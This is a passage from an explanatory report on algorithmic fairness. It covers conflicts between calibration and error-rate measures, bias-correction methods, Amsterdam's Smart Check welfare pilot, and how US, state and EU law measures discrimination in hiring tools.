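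Researchers call this the problem of inframarginality. A double standard would show up at the margin, among people whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates also count everyone far from the threshold, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same. The coin example works because most people in room A are clear cases, while everyone in room B is close to 50%.

The objection shows that a gap in error rates does not prove a double standard, but a particular gap could still be unfair. The objection holds only if the scores are accurate. If the doctor's risk estimates were too high for group A, the same table would describe an injustice, and nobody could tell from the false positive rates alone.

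#### How to discriminate with a calibrated score

Calibration does not prove fairness either, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn. A lender's scores can be calibrated even if it discriminates by leaving out information that would help good applicants from one group.

Suppose 80% of applicants in the north of a city repay their loans and 60% in the south do, with no difference between Black and white residents of the same area. In the south, half the applicants have steady incomes and repay 90% of the time, while the other half repay 30% of the time. A lender ignores income and gives everyone in the north a score of 80% and everyone in the south a score of 60%. These scores are calibrated for both races. If the lender sets a threshold of 70%, it will reject everyone in the south, including those with a 90% chance of repaying. If most Black applicants live there, the lender will reject most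 of them without recording anyone's race or setting a different threshold for each race.

A calibrated score can still discriminate if it leaves out relevant information. An employer could do this by scoring applicants on their college and ignoring their work experience. This resembles redlining, the former practice of refusing loans in mostly Black neighbourhoods. An auditor who checked only calibration would miss the problem, and would have to ask what information the system left out.

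#### Judging decisions by their results

Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that organisations should compare the consequences of possible policies instead of building a formal definition of fairness into the algorithm. For a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class, they prove that several popular definitions almost always lead to a policy that does worse on both counts than another policy the college could have chosen. One definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of qualifications.

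Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of decision makers. These definitions treat bias as a departure from maximum profit, so an employer or lender whose decisions maximized profit would count as unbiased. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare, between and within groups.

Judging an algorithm by its consequences avoids satisfying a fairness formula in a way that harms the people the formula was meant to help. But someone has to decide how much each consequence matters. That is fairly easy in diabetes screening, where an unnecessary test benefits nobody, but much harder in college admissions or hiring, where places are limited and people disagree about how much diversity is worth.

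### Would the same result be unfair in ordinary hiring?

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the debate about algorithms has drifted away from ordinary judgements about discrimination. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from getting experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. Among both men and women, a hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

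The committee approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84%) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are qualified. Yet changing the name on an application would make no difference, so a correspondence audit would find no bias, and few people would say that the committee discriminates against men.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we cannot consistently hold all of these views:

- The committee is not unfair merely because its approval is less reliable for women.
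- Fairness has the same requirements in hiring and in criminal sentencing.
- A risk score used in sentencing is unfair if it is less reliable for one race.

He would give up the last one, at least when the difference in reliability comes from different base rates. Some might instead say that sentencing is different because it harms people or because the state does it. He replies that our judgement of the committee would not change if the job turned out to be bad or if the employer were the government. He admits that this does not prove the two cases are alike, but puts the burden of proof on those who think they differ.

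Lippert-Rasmussen also turns an argument for calibration against calibration itself. The philosopher Robert Long had argued that a higher false positive rate gives Black defendants no reason to wish they belonged to another group, since COMPAS would have given the same score to a white defendant with the same record. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that an unqualified man in his example has no reason to wish he were a woman, because the committee would approve him 10% of the time either way. If Long's reasoning shows that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, it shows the same about unequal reliability. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, found that equal error rates and the absence of envy between groups are equivalent only under certain conditions, which suggests that such arguments depend on the circumstances.

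The hiring example counts more against Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, than against Hedden. The committee gives only a yes or a no, and its decisions violate predictive parity, which Hedden also considers unnecessary for fairness. His claim is about scores that people read as probabilities. If the committee had told the employer that every approved applicant had an 84% chance of being qualified, it would have been badly wrong about the women, and men could reasonably have complained.

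The example also relies on a narrow idea of bias, because a correspondence audit cannot detect disparate impact. In a later version, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Lippert-Rasmussen allows that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

Calibration and error rates compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so records distorted by prejudice can hide a system's bias or make a fair system look biased.

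Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups will commit a crime. Police will arrest 120 of the offenders in the first group but only 60 in the second, because they patrol the first group's neighbourhood more heavily. The table compares two imaginary tools, one that identifies every future offender and one that identifies only those the police will arrest. Like most real evaluations, it counts people as offenders only if they are arrested.

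| | Finds every offender: first / second group | Finds everyone who will be arrested: first / second group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 20% / 20% | 12% / 6% |
| Measured true positive rate | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Measured false positive rate | 9.1% / 14.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 60% / 30% | 100% / 100% |

Judged against arrest records, the tool that predicts crime correctly seems biased against the second group. The tool that copies the pattern of policing seems perfect, although it labels twice as many people dangerous in the first group when both groups offend equally often. Only the selection rates reveal the problem, because they do not depend on the records. But equal selection rates are the right test here only because the true base rates are equal, and an auditor with only arrest records would not know that.

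Judges noticed this difficulty long before machine learning. Hellman cites *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed out that police arrested more young men for drunk driving. Justice William Brennan suspected that police arrested reckless young men but escorted reckless young women home.

Prejudiced records are a much more serious problem for managers' ratings, arrests and annotators' judgements of offensive posts than for face matching. Sandra Mayson, whom Hellman cites, suggests that courts should predict only arrests for serious violent crime, because biased policing probably distorts those records less.

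Accurate records can raise a moral problem too. Suppose people who were abused by their parents as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison longer for that reason may be predicting accurately, but it also makes them suffer again for a wrong someone else did to them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She thinks unequal error ratios between races are a reason to check whether the data are accurate and, if they are, to hesitate before using them.

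### Judging the whole arrangement

Some critics think the debate focuses on the wrong thing. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Green has since defended a substantive view of fairness, which involves assessing the social arrangement around a prediction as well as the prediction itself.

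On this view, people who compare fairness measures usually take too much for granted. They accept that Black and white defendants have different rates of rearrest and that a high score leads to jail, and then ask how to divide the mistakes. A reformer could instead ask why the rates differ and whether a court should jail people because of a prediction at all. If a high score led to help with housing or addiction, a false positive would do far less harm, so a difference in false positive rates would matter less. The theorems would still hold, but courts would no longer have to choose between two serious injustices.

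The substantive view also allows complaints that don't depend on comparing groups. A defendant might object that the state has no right to imprison anyone for a crime they have not committed, and equalizing error rates across races would not address that objection.

Hedden agrees with part of this. He compares algorithms to a charge for driving in a city at busy times, which costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. The best response may be to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, rather than design the charge to reduce both traffic and inequality. In the same way, a government could keep an accurate algorithm and address injustice through other policies. He accepts that this may be politically impossible, or beyond the power of a company that only sells the software. In those cases, he says, it may be right to change or abandon an algorithm even if it is fair in itself.

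The weakness of the substantive view is that it gives less definite advice on narrow decisions. An employer choosing between two résumé-scoring products cannot reform the schools its applicants attended. It can choose how to use the scores, for example to offer training instead of rejecting people, but it still needs a way to compare the two products.

### Facts, values and the word "fair"

Part of this dispute is factual. Better evidence could help establish whether the gap in COMPAS's errors reflects real differences in reoffending or differences in policing, how risk is spread within each group, and whether a more accurate tool exists. With this information, people who disagree about which definition is right might still reach the same verdict on a particular system.

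Other disagreements are about values, and more data would not resolve them. One is how bad it is to jail a harmless person compared with releasing a dangerous one. Another is whose interests count. Aziz Huq argues that a court should consider all the ways a risk score harms and benefits a racial minority, including the benefit to members who would otherwise become victims of crime. Hellman thinks the relevant comparison is between the Black and white people whom the algorithm scores. In her view, a Black defendant whom it wrongly labels dangerous has a complaint even if the algorithm makes other Black people safer.

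Some of the disagreement is about what the word "fair" should apply to. Hedden applies it to whether a prediction treats individuals differently because of their group. Hellman is concerned with how the people scored are treated relative to each other, and Green with the society that produces differences between groups and the decisions that follow from them. These claims can all be true of the same system. A judge could agree with Hedden that a risk score is fair and still have good reasons not to jail anyone because of it.

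## How far can the conflict be reduced in practice?

The conflict is small when groups have similar base rates, predictions are accurate and people will accept modest gaps. Otherwise, most corrections shrink one disparity by enlarging another, and many also make the system less accurate. A correction can also fail once the system is in use. Amsterdam removed a bias against applicants without Dutch nationality from a program for checking welfare claims, but in a live trial the program wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

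### Three places to intervene

Developers can change the training data, the training procedure or the way an organisation turns finished scores into decisions.

#### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others, so that a person's group no longer predicts the recorded answer. Kamiran and Calders proposed the method in 2012, as Narla notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). In the earlier hiring example, 500 of the 1,000 people in group A were qualified and 200 of the 1,000 in group B, or 35% overall. If qualifications were unrelated to group, each group would have 350 qualified members. The developer then takes three steps:

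1. Divide the expected number of people of each kind by the actual number. Qualified members of group A get a weight of 350/500 = 0.7 and those of group B 350/200 = 1.75. Unqualified members get 650/500 = 1.3 and 650/800 = 0.81.
2. Multiply the penalty for each training mistake by that person's weight.
3. Train the program as usual.

The program learns from data in which both groups seem to have a base rate of 35%. But the base rates of real applicants still differ, so the impossibility theorems apply as soon as the employer uses the program.

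#### Adding a fairness constraint

Instead of minimising only the prediction error, a developer can make training minimise this sum:

prediction error + *λ* × gap between groups

The gap might be the difference in average score between qualified members of the two groups, and *λ* sets how much the gap counts. Suppose one version has an error of 0.18 and a gap of 0.10, and another has an error of 0.19 and a gap of 0.02. With *λ* at 0.05, the sums are 0.185 and 0.191, so training picks the first. With *λ* at 0.5, the sums are 0.23 and 0.20, so training picks the second.

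#### Setting a threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues' method for equalized odds leaves the program alone and changes only the decisions:

1. For each group, calculate the true and false positive rates at every threshold, using people whose true answers are known.
2. Choose thresholds with the same true positive rate. Suppose a threshold of 60 in group A and 50 in group B both give 80%. This achieves equal opportunity.
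3. Compare the false positive rates. If they are 10% in group A and 15% in group B, equalized odds requires worse decisions for group A. For one in 14 of its members, chosen at random, the tool ignores the score and says yes with a probability of 80%. The true positive rate stays at 80%, and the false positive rate rises to (13 × 10% + 80%)/14 = 15%.

Nobody in group B gains anything from the third step.

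An employer that buys its software cannot use the first two methods, because they require control over training. It can apply separate thresholds to scores from any model, but it must know each applicant's group when it decides. Editing a language model's activations, as Karvonen and Marks did, also avoids retraining.

### Are separate thresholds unequal treatment?

In the example, applicants with a score of 55 are accepted if they are in group B and rejected if they are in group A. Since they differ only in their group, a rejected applicant can reasonably call this disparate treatment.

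The best argument for using different thresholds for different groups is that people with equal scores may not be equally likely to be qualified. If 70% of group A's members with a score of 60 are qualified, and 70% of group B's members with a score of 50 are, then thresholds of 60 and 50 apply the same standard to both groups, while a single threshold would hold group B to a higher one. This argument fails if the scores are calibrated within each group. A lower threshold then admits people who are less likely to be qualified, and its defenders need another justification, such as making up for past exclusion or sharing the burden of mistakes.

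An employer can sometimes avoid the choice. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a calibrated score can lead to equal error rates even when the decision maker applies the same rule to both groups. The hiring tool's calibrated scores produced equal error rates at a threshold of 50%. Equal error rates still generally require giving up some accuracy. Reweighting and training constraints also avoid separate thresholds, but the developer still uses people's groups to shape what the program learns, and the program may reward proxies for group membership as a result.

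### The price of keeping calibration

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to keep scores calibrated within groups while equalising one kind of error between them. The method withholds information about people in the group with the more accurate scores.

The hiring tool's calibrated scores averaged 74.7% for qualified people in group A and 54.4% in group B, which is 25.3 and 45.6 points short of certainty. If everyone in group A simply received the group's base rate of 50%, the shortfall there would be 50 points. To raise it from 25.3 to 45.6, the employer must replace the scores of this share of group A:

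(45.6 − 25.3)/(50 − 25.3) ≈ 82%

It chooses these people at random and gives each a score of 50%. The scores remain calibrated because half of any large random sample from group A is qualified. But the qualified members of group B are no better off, and the gap between unqualified people in the two groups widens. Their average score rises from 25.3% to 45.6% in group A and stays at 11.4% in group B.

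Pleiss and colleagues object that their own method makes predictions strictly worse for one group and chooses at random which of its members are harmed. They prove that the first problem is unavoidable if the scores must stay calibrated and the other group's scores cannot improve. On income data, the method equalised underestimates for men and women but widened the gap in overestimates. On the COMPAS data, it could not equalise the false positive measure, because even giving every white defendant the same score would not have raised the white group's figure enough. They conclude that a more accurate score for Black defendants, from more data or better features, would help most.

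Another response is to weaken calibration. A condition called spanning requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores of its members. If 25% of a group is qualified and nobody in it scores below 40%, the tool overrates the whole group and fails the condition. Unlike calibration, spanning is compatible with equalized odds when base rates differ. Suppose the hiring tool gave a score of 80% to everyone it selected and 10% to everyone it rejected. Its error rates would be equal across the groups, and both base rates, 50% and 20%, would lie between the two scores. But candidates who scored 80% would have an 89% chance of being qualified in group A and a 67% chance in group B, a difference that calibration is supposed to prevent. Spanning's proponents offer it as a minimum requirement alongside equalized odds, but it is a very weak one, since one high and one low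 score in each group can satisfy it.

### Accepting small gaps

The theorems matter less if nearly equal rates are good enough. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated how much room a tolerance creates. They first required the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy to differ between groups by no more than *γ*. If base rates differ by *d*, and *d* is at least 2*γ*, the share of all possible combinations of error rates that qualify is

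4*γ*/*d* − 4*γ*²/*d*²

When base rates differ by 20 points, a tolerance of 5 points allows 75% of the combinations, and a tolerance of 1 point allows 19%. Many of these combinations describe useless systems, such as one that is wrong half the time.

Bell and colleagues then used real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other subjects. For each of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a trait such as sex or race, they looked for a set of people to select that nearly equalised false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values across groups. They found one for at least some shortlist sizes in 29 combinations. One of the three failures was a loan dataset in which base rates ranged from 10.5% to 25.4% across education levels.

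The experiment used a generous tolerance, requiring each group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group, so positive predictive values of 70% and 56% would pass. This tolerance could be met even with the COMPAS base rates. If the true positive rate were 60% for both groups and the positive predictive values were 68% for Black defendants and 60% for white defendants, the false positive rates would be 30% and 26%, and all three comparisons would pass. The actual gap in COMPAS's false positive rates was much larger than the base rates required under such a tolerance.

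Bell and colleagues' search also used the true outcomes to decide whom to select. This proves that acceptable selections exist, but an employer has to find one without knowing who is qualified. The result therefore gives developers good reason to look for a system that nearly satisfies several definitions of fairness, but it is weak evidence that they will find one.

### Moving unfairness or reducing it

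A correction may shrink the total disparity or merely move it. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation that distinguishes the two. Let *Y* be the true answer, *Z* the score and *G* the group (1 for group A, 0 for group B). They assume that the scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group, and define two quantities:

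- Miscalibration, *C*, is how much more often the true answer is yes in group A than in group B among people with the same score.
- Imbalance, *B*, is how much higher scores are in group A than in group B among people with the same true answer.

Both are weighted sums that count most where there are many people from both groups. The proof uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

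1. Splitting the covariance of *Y* and *G* by score gives Cov(*Y*, *G*) = *C* + Cov(*Z*, *G*).
2. Splitting the last term by true answer gives Cov(*Z*, *G*) = *B* + Cov(E[*Z*|*Y*], *G*), where E[*Z*|*Y*] is the average score of people with a given true answer.
3. Combining the two gives *B* + *C* = Cov(*Y* − E[*Z*|*Y*], *G*).

For yes-or-no outcomes, this becomes

*B* + *C* = mean squared error × (group A's share of the true yeses − its share of the true noes)

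The hiring tool's scores are calibrated in each group, so *C* is zero. Group A has 71% of the qualified people and 38% of the unqualified ones, a difference of 0.33. The scores' mean squared error is 0.109, so *B* must be 0.109 × 0.33 ≈ 0.036. When the employer withholds 82% of group A's scores, the imbalance among qualified people disappears, but the mean squared error rises to 0.160 and the total rises by almost half, to 0.053.

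Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in the COMPAS data. Correction methods from two public toolkits tended to reduce one kind of unfairness but increase another, and total unfairness grew. Penalising imbalance among people who were arrested again more heavily produced more miscalibration. Giving the program more features made it more accurate and reduced the total. Better information is therefore the surest way to ease the conflict, provided the recorded outcomes are right. However, the total is a net figure, so biases in opposite directions can cancel out.

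#### Predicting quantities

The conflict need not arise when a program predicts an amount, such as sales, instead of a yes or no. The third step of the proof still holds, but the covariance can be zero even if the predictions are imperfect and the groups differ.

In a version of Elzayn and Goldin's example, employees' sales are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A program can predict only whether someone will be in the upper or lower half, so it gives each person the average for that half, 75 or 25. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half both groups' sales are spread in the same way. Average sales are 70 in group A and 30 in group B. In both groups, people with the same prediction have the same average sales, and people with the same sales get the same prediction. Both kinds of fairness hold exactly, although the predictions are wrong by 12.5 on average.

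This depends on an unusual feature of the program, whose prediction jumps from 25 to 75 between people who sell 49 and 51. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if group A's share rises steadily with sales and the predictions for any two people never differ by more than their sales do. The second condition is common because programs tend to make cautious predictions. The conflict also returns if the employer classifies people only as suitable or unsuitable. For example, if only people who sell more than 70 count as suitable and the employer hires everyone with a prediction of 75, the false positive rate is 78% in group A and 4% in group B.

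### Do the corrections work?

Narla tested separate thresholds in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education, using a tool from Fairlearn, a free fairness toolkit. When set to equalise selection rates, the tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 points. Where the gap had been under 5 points, the tool slightly widened it in three of four cases. In farm loans, for example, one model's gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

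Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, too few to calculate a stable rate. Among groups of at least 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of 14 cases. The one failure disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds using people the model had not been trained on. Some of the 14 cases are repeated tests on the same law-school data, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent tests would be.

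The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law-school data, three models reduced the gap by 96% to 97%, but one lost 16 percentage points of accuracy and another lost only 1. A smaller gap can also overstate the improvement. One loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the rates were nearly equal, because the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%, although only 20% actually defaulted. The tool also changed the balance between the two kinds of error, so the fairness requirement may not be responsible for the whole increase.

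Correcting the data can make a system look fairer than it is. Narla cites Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. The results looked fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study. Equalising how often each group has a good record does not correct any prejudice in the individual records.

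### Amsterdam's welfare program

The best-documented attempt to build and correct a fair system for public use is Smart Check, which Amsterdam designed to find welfare applications that needed investigation. The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, and ran the group's tests on confidential data. Investigations can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article.

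The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The program used 15 features, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Before using it on live claims, the city ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts check the results, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows how the original version treated people with and without Dutch nationality.

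| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged for investigation) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against people without Dutch nationality, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch people. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Even when this measure is equal, people who do not need investigation can be more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, the false positive rates would still have been 26% and 35%, because a smaller share of the second group did not need investigation.

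People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city corrected this by reweighting the applications. Among those that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applications from people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among those that did not. The two groups were then wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the gap in positive predictive values between Dutch and other applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. A more accurate program could have narrowed several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling the conflict between measures mathematically guaranteed.

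From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected program on all new applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others, the opposite of the original pattern. The program was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly increased them, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam shelved it that November.

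Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations, but not why the bias changed direction. The pilot also had no comparison group, because the program had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. In the earlier test, caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, so abandoning the program did not make the process unbiased.

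In March 2022, a council that included welfare recipients had asked the city to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equal error rates would not have resolved that objection. Hilde Weerts, who co-wrote a 2023 paper on the Fairlearn toolkit, similarly says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

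## Which measures of fairness do laws and auditors use?

Hiring rules that specify a measure mostly compare selection rates, while tests of facial recognition compare error rates. Many newer laws require companies to look for bias or avoid it but don't specify a measure. The US federal government is withdrawing the best-known numerical rule, which dates from 1978.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain when a hiring test counts as discriminatory. The Guidelines start from demographic parity but allow a margin. Under the four-fifths rule (EEOC, 1978), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

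The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) applied the rule to hiring software. In its example, 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores, and 48 white and 12 Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 50%, well below the limit.

The rule is crude because it ignores how many people the rates describe. If an employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 60%, but a gap of two people could easily be due to chance. If a larger employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 90%, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and suggested that employers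 ask software vendors whether they had relied on it or on a test of statistical significance, which courts often use.

The result also depends on whether the ratio compares acceptance rates or rejection rates. If a tool accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 92%, but women are five times as likely as men to be rejected.

An employer that fails the four-fifths test can defend its tool by validating it, for example with data showing that the scores predict important parts of job performance. The Guidelines also tell employers to investigate, where feasible, whether a group's lower scores correspond to lower performance at work, a question close to calibration. Unequal selection rates therefore prompt an inquiry whose outcome depends largely on the tool's accuracy. The invented hiring tool with equal error rates had an impact ratio of 53%, so it would fail the four-fifths test,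 but the employer might be able to defend it through validation.

The agencies normally look at the whole hiring process before examining its parts. Suppose software shortlists 50% of men and 35% of women, and interviewers then hire 20% of the shortlisted men and 28% of the shortlisted women. Overall, 10% of the men and 9.8% of the women get jobs, so the agencies would not usually take action over the software, despite its impact ratio of 70%. A woman the software rejected could still sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step.

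### New York City's published audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must notify candidates and publish an independent bias audit every year, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains.

The city's rules tell auditors how to calculate the results. If the tool gives a yes or a no, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If it gives a score, there are three steps:

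1. Find the median score of everyone the tool assessed.
2. Calculate the share of each group that scored above the median.
3. Divide each group's share by the highest group's share.

The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

The median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women are above the median. The published ratio is 92%. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 70 of them are men, women's selection rate is 43% of men's.

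The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 40% and keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability. It also does not measure how many qualified people the tool rejected, so nobody can calculate true or false positive rates from it. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They may also combine records from several employers that use the same product, which can hide a problem with one employer's settings.

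Employers also decide for themselves whether their software is covered, since the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. This makes violations hard to find. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

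According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying violations by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants can hardly report these employers, because they often do not know that software has screened them. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as Mills notes. The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

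### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority (Executive Order 14281). The Justice Department quotes the order's claim that disparate-impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

The department's Office of Legal Counsel developed the argument in its opinion of June 2026, which concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had done better than others on a promotion exam. Using the results risked a disparate-impact lawsuit, so the city discarded them. The Court ruled that discarding them because of the candidates' race was illegal discrimination.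 The same reasoning strengthens the objection to setting a different threshold for each race.

The opinion also criticizes the cost of validation. The Guidelines list 34 essential items that an employer must document in one common type of study. The Office of Legal Counsel would instead accept any practice that is a reasonable way of serving a valid business interest. A worker who proposed an alternative would have to prove that it was equally effective, including in cost, and would lose if that was reasonably debatable.

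The EEOC pointed out in 2023 that developing an algorithm can produce several versions that work about equally well, and that an employer could be liable for not choosing a less discriminatory one. Under the 2026 opinion, a rejected applicant would have to prove that the versions were equally effective, usually without access to any of them.

Former leaders of the agency called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The opinion does not bind courts or prevent private lawsuits, so an employer that stops checking its selection rates could build up years of liability without noticing.

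The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That risk could explain the result, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress had aimed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Neither the opinion nor the Guidelines address age discrimination, so they don't directly govern the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*.

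Several agencies have since acted on the same view:

- In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Without them, the agency would lose a source of evidence about disparities.
- The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules on 31 July. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.
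- The EEOC sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The government's timetable projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review. Other agencies could continue to apply the Guidelines. Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the EEOC's four-fifths rule, but courts could still compare selection rates because the three-step test for disparate impact is in the statute.

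### Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The prohibition covers discriminatory effects, so an applicant does not have to prove intent. The Act also forbids employers to use postal codes as a proxy for a protected group, but it does not set a ratio or error rate at which an effect becomes discriminatory.

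Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state replaced it with a new law, SB 26-189, in May 2026. Mills writes that the new law also requires reasonable care, but this is a secondary account of rewritten legislation and may be wrong. Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, and a company could meet it while measuring fairness in any of several ways.

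Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers facing discrimination claims from using an automated tool's involvement as a defence. The law covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but does not have to, and testing does not guarantee protection. As in Illinois, employers have to guess which comparison the authorities will find persuasive. From October 2027, employers will also have to disclose what a tool is for, what kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people.

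### The EU's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates is high-risk. So are systems that identify people from a distance by their faces, but the Act exempts verification, such as unlocking a phone.

Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Their training data must be sufficiently representative of the people their customers will use the system on. They must document the metrics they used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts and, where appropriate, tell customers how well the system performs for specific groups. The Act does not say which metrics to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Technical standards may specify some of this, but a standard for data quality or testing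 would not necessarily choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates.

Companies that make hiring software assess their own compliance, while those that make remote facial recognition software generally need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied recognised standards. Two people must separately confirm a facial recognition match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

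To look for bias, a developer may need to know people's race, health or sexual orientation, which European data protection law normally forbids companies to process. The Act therefore makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The developer must show that the processing is strictly necessary and that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must restrict access, may not pass the data to others, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so developers can test for gaps in either under the ordinary data protection rules. The exception lets companies use sensitive data they can lawfully obtain, but does not oblige applicants to reveal their race.

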